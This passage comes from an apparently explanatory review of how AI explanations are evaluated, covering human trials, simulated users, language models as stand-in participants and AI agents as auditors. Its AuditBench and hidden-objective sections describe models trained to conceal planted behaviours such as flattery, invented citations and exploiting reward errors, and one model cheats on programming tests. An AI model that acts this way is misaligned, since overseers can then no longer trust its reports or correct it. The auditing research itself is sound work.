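| people know when a given kind of reason is unreliable | Theoretical argument by Guo, Ustun and Hullman | No |

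Some of these conditions conflict. If a detector is right on 98 images out of 100, reviewers who reject many of its verdicts could become much more accurate with any display that persuades them to agree. But they have little reason to check every verdict for the two errors, even when the explanation makes checking easy. A laboratory that employs reviewers mainly to catch those errors should judge an explanation by how often people reject wrong verdicts, because overall accuracy could rise even as reviewers catch fewer errors.

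## Can simulated users or AI investigators stand in for people?

Finding out when explanations help will take many more experiments, and experiments with people are slow. At roughly 350 people per arm to detect a three-point gain, comparing ten explanations with an advice-only arm would take almost 4,000 people. The problem is worse with experts, such as the fraud analysts who worked with Chen and Talwalkar and had to take time from their regular jobs. Most studies therefore compare a few well-known methods. If a program could stand in for the participants, a developer could screen dozens of methods.

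Such a program doesn't have to match people's scores. To choose between explanations, a developer only needs it to rank them as a human trial would. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which the program is certain to put two explanations in the right order:

|program's error on A − program's error on B| < |people's score with A − people's score with B|

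Suppose people score 70% with a heatmap and 76% with a written reason, while the program scores 90% and 93%. The program's scores are too high by 20 and 17 points, but it still ranks the written reason first because those errors differ by only three points, less than the six-point gap between people's scores. If people had scored 70% and 72%, the same errors would give 90% and 89%, and the developer would pick the wrong explanation. Substitutes are therefore most reliable for large differences, which also need the fewest human participants to detect.

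Small human trials are a poor way to check whether a program can stand in for people. If one explanation is truly three points better than another, a trial with 20 people per arm and 20 decisions each ranks the two correctly only about 75% of the time. Two such trials would give the same ranking about 62% of the time, so a program whose ranking differs from one trial's may well be right.

### Training an algorithm on what people would see

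Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replace the participant with an ordinary machine-learning model. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose the question that participants would answer, and build a set of cases with known answers. Each case contains what a participant would see, such as a person's data and the SHAP score for each feature.
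2. Train an algorithm on some of the cases to predict the answer. This corresponds to the practice round in a human experiment.
3. Score the algorithm on new cases.

The researcher repeats this with each explanation and once without any. A higher score means the material on the screen contains more information about the answer.

Chen and colleagues tried three questions: what a model would predict for a given case, whether its output would rise if a certain feature increased, and whether its training data contained a planted error. The error replaced the real age of some high earners with the average age. For the first question, they compared the algorithm with people in an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two, they recruited 20 online participants per condition, who practised on 15 cases and then answered 15 more. One explanation came from a generalised additive model (GAM),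 which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can display the curves.

| Question | Explanation | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (rules) | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Will the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Do the data contain the error? | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
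| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

The algorithm identified the explanations that helped people most but was less informative about the rest. On the second question, it ranked the three weaker conditions in the opposite order from people, although the differences between them could be due to chance. LIME also improved the algorithm's performance by 39 points but people's by only 21. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on statistically significant differences between simulations.

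The method can also show how much material people need. The algorithm detected the data error 63% of the time with SHAP scores for a single case, 84% with ten cases and 99.8% with a hundred. The researchers therefore gave participants scatter plots of 1,000 cases. If participants had seen one case at a time, they would have failed because the screen contained too little information, however well they read it.

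However, an algorithm trained on the right answers measures only how much information an explanation contains. Seeing the AI's overall accuracy or the random heatmap helped people judge hotel reviews, but neither would help a trained algorithm, because neither contains information about which reviews are deceptive. Guo and colleagues, who devised the ideal-agent calculation, also object that the information in an explanation does not capture its full value. The method also misses the harm a distracting explanation can do, because a well-trained algorithm learns to ignore it and people may not.

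### A check against professional fraud analysts

All three questions were about a model or its training data, but reviewers usually have to decide something about the world. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried the method on such a decision. They used the orders that three professional analysts had reviewed in the 2024 fraud study. For each condition, they trained an algorithm on 1,000 orders and tested it on 500 more. The figures below are percent dollar regret, so lower is better.

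| Information shown with the order | Fraud model alone | Trained algorithm | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation made a significant difference to the algorithm or to the analysts, and Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence for the method. The evidence is weak, because a simulation that could never detect a benefit would also have found no difference. The algorithm and the analysts also ranked the four conditions differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.2. Analysts did best with the score alone, which came third for the algorithm. Both did worst with LIME, but each condition used different orders, and the fraud model on its own also did worst on the LIME orders, so those orders may have been harder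 to judge or more expensive to get wrong.

The algorithm predicted analysts' decisions on individual orders no better than the original fraud score did, so it can't identify the orders where an explanation would change an analyst's mind. A more demanding check would use a task where explanations did help professionals, such as the circuit-board inspection, and see whether the simulation picks the heatmap.

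Martin and colleagues also used their simulation to look for a faster way to review orders. Removing the order's data and leaving only the score and the explanation barely changed the algorithm's regret with TreeInterpreter (7.2% instead of 7.1%), but regret rose to 15.2% with LIME. An analyst might therefore need to read only six features instead of 112. But the analysts said in interviews that many features matter about equally when an order is legitimate, so they might not be comfortable approving one based on six. The simulation made it easier to find this hypothesis, but testing it requires analysts.

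### Language models as participants

Researchers can give a language model the same instructions they give people, so it can take part in an experiment without special training. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven models repeat a study of explanations about drink-driving limits and chemical safety. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied with the model and with whether it could see its earlier answers.

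Kenny and colleagues ran a broader check with 14 models and five human studies. The average rank correlation with people was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. GPT-5 mini did best, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B worst, at 0.31.

These averages overstate how well the models predicted human results. Two of the studies measured what people said they would do, such as watch a recommended film. The three that measured performance each compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in only six orders, so a random order would give a correlation of at least 0.5 half of the time. Exact matches are more informative. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order in a study of learning from explanations, four in a study of decisions with AI advice, and six in a study where health professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data. That is 18 matches out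 of 42, compared with seven expected by chance. The models clearly captured something about how people respond, but they got the full order wrong in the other 24 cases.

Some of the mismatches may be due to the human results. In the learning study, people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, and Kenny and colleagues treated this order as certain. The decision study had no group that received advice without an explanation, so even a perfect match would not show that a model can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice.

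A model's performance on one task is a poor predictor of its performance on another. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the human ranking exactly in the learning and decision studies, but scored −0.5 in the training-data study. Kenny and colleagues recommend trying several models and then testing the shortlisted explanations on people.

A language model may not need an explanation to predict a classifier's output, which is one reason for caution about using it in place of a person. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as the occupation a classifier would assign to a biography. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so anyone who always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, models that knew only the names of the categories scored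 above 70%, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without having seen any of its outputs. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. For dentists, one explanation listed words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed academic terms that counted against the category. The models averaged 71.2% on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons with either type of explanation.

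Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0" stops the model from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. One that revealed only that Class 0 meant "surgeon", and nothing about how the classifier worked, beat every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including this explanation as a baseline, like a placebo, and using more cases where the classifier is wrong.

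### Written justifications for face-matching models

Models can also take explanations written by other models as input. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) used four vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to compare 200,000 pairs of photographs. In half of the pairs, both photographs showed the same person. For each pair, two models gave a similarity score and a written justification, and a third made the final judgment. The researchers tested 12 combinations of models and varied what the third one received.

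The results below are equal error rates, which are the error rates at the threshold where the system accepts different people as often as it rejects the same person. The averages are calculated from the published results for the 12 combinations.

| What the deciding model received | Best combination | Average of 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.17% | 1.66% |
| Scores and justifications | 1.22% | 1.67% |
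| Photographs and scores | 1.08% | 1.69% |
| Photographs, scores and justifications | 1.06% | 1.49% |

In the best combination, justifications barely helped once the deciding model had the photographs and scores. At a stricter threshold, which allowed one false match per 1,000 pairs of different people, that combination missed slightly more true matches with justifications (7.2%) than without (6.5%).

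The averages are a little more favourable, and the improvement came almost entirely from the two weaker deciding models, InternVL3 and Ovis. Their average error rate was 1.42% with scores alone, rose to 2.08% when they also received the photographs, and fell to 1.61% with justifications. The justifications may have directed these models to the right features, or may just have made them follow the other models' scores more closely.

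These results don't show whether justifications would help a human reviewer, because no people took part. A model that sees the photographs can produce a similar justification itself, so another model's text may add little. A human novice, by contrast, may not know what to compare, and the short lesson about ears and facial marks showed that words can improve face matching. Justifications can also expose mistakes. In one crowded photograph, the text revealed that two models had compared the wrong people, which a score alone could not have shown.

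But justifications could also make reviewers' judgments worse. In one false match, the models accurately described similarities between two different people. A reviewer could check every statement, find it true and still accept the wrong match. Testing this would require people to judge such pairs with and without the justifications.

### AI agents as auditors

In some audits, the explanations are meant for an AI system. A developer who plans to have AI agents search new models for problems can test tools directly on those agents and does not need to show that people would respond the same way.

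This work grew out of an exercise with human teams by Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, but success depended heavily on access to samples of those data. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which did not have the data, failed, but a single team's failure could also reflect its skill or luck. The exercise is hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again.

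Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such tests repeatable in *AuditBench* by using an AI investigator. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in each of 56 language models and trained the models not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had an extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another model checked whether any described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every set-up 16 times on every model.

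With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which had a second model write a varied batch of prompts, raised this to 52–58%. Tools that read or changed the investigated model's internal activity, which are closer to explanations, did less well. On the easiest group of models, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the hardest group, no tool added more than 2.1 points, and most lowered the investigator's success rate.

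The researchers had also tested the tools without an investigator. They put a tool's output into a single prompt and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to guess the behaviour, or had a model check whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests did not always help the investigator, for several reasons:

- It neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing raw text, it never used it.
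- Some tools distracted it. Summaries of earlier test conversations helped it find a model that deferred to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17). But it then missed a concern for animal welfare that it usually found by chatting (37 of 64, down from 60). Runs in which it read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often.
- It did not always work out what the evidence meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that merely passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into describable features, pointed to programming-problem formats. The investigator went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code.

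These failures resemble those of people who skip an explanation or let it distract them from something more important, though the causes may differ. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the tools better. Still, the failures show that a tool's output can contain the answer without making its user more successful, even when that user is an AI agent.

### A toxicity audit with a simulated auditor

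Guo and colleagues measured this kind of gap with their ideal agent. They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. In each test case, the auditor saw a comment and one model's continuation, then judged whether that model was toxic. The explanations described the one to five most important features that a sparse autoencoder found. Qwen3-14B, a language model, both wrote these descriptions and acted as the auditor.

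One or two features did not make Qwen3-14B more accurate. Its accuracy rose by two percentage points with three features, three points with four features and four points with five. The ideal agent gained almost everything it could from the first three features, so Qwen3-14B was failing to use some useful information. Guo and colleagues suggest that training might help.

They call these gains the behavioural value, although no people took part. A human auditor might find the descriptions harder to use than the model that wrote them did. The fourth and fifth features also helped, which is odd because they contained almost no new information. Qwen3-14B may have missed the pattern until it was repeated, or longer lists may have made it more likely to answer "toxic". Testing random features as a placebo and counting hits and false alarms separately would help distinguish these possibilities.

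### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know the right answer, as they did when testing whether people notice a biased model. But a tool may detect traces of the planting instead of the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing a behaviour and others on example conversations showing it. Their best tool, which has a model continue raw text, succeeded in over 80% of runs on the models trained on documents but was much less useful on the others. It may have worked partly because those models reproduced something like the documents, which would not exist for a bias that arose by accident.

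Planted flaws are also simpler than natural ones. Each can be described in a sentence, so a judge can easily tell whether an investigator has found it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow retraining changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas natural problems may be more diffuse. But planted flaws may be harder to find in other ways, because the researchers trained the models to conceal them, whereas a model with an accidental demographic bias has not been trained to hide it.

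The most important difference may be that every model in the benchmark had a planted flaw. Success required one correct guess out of ten, with no penalty for the other nine. An auditor of a real system doesn't know whether it has a flaw, and nine false accusations would take a lot of work to investigate. Adding models without a planted flaw would show how often each tool leads to a false alarm.

Developers could get closer to real conditions by using older models whose flaws were discovered only after release. Investigators would receive the original model and a corrected version without knowing which was which. The investigators would have to be people who had not heard of the flaw, or AI models trained before anyone reported it.
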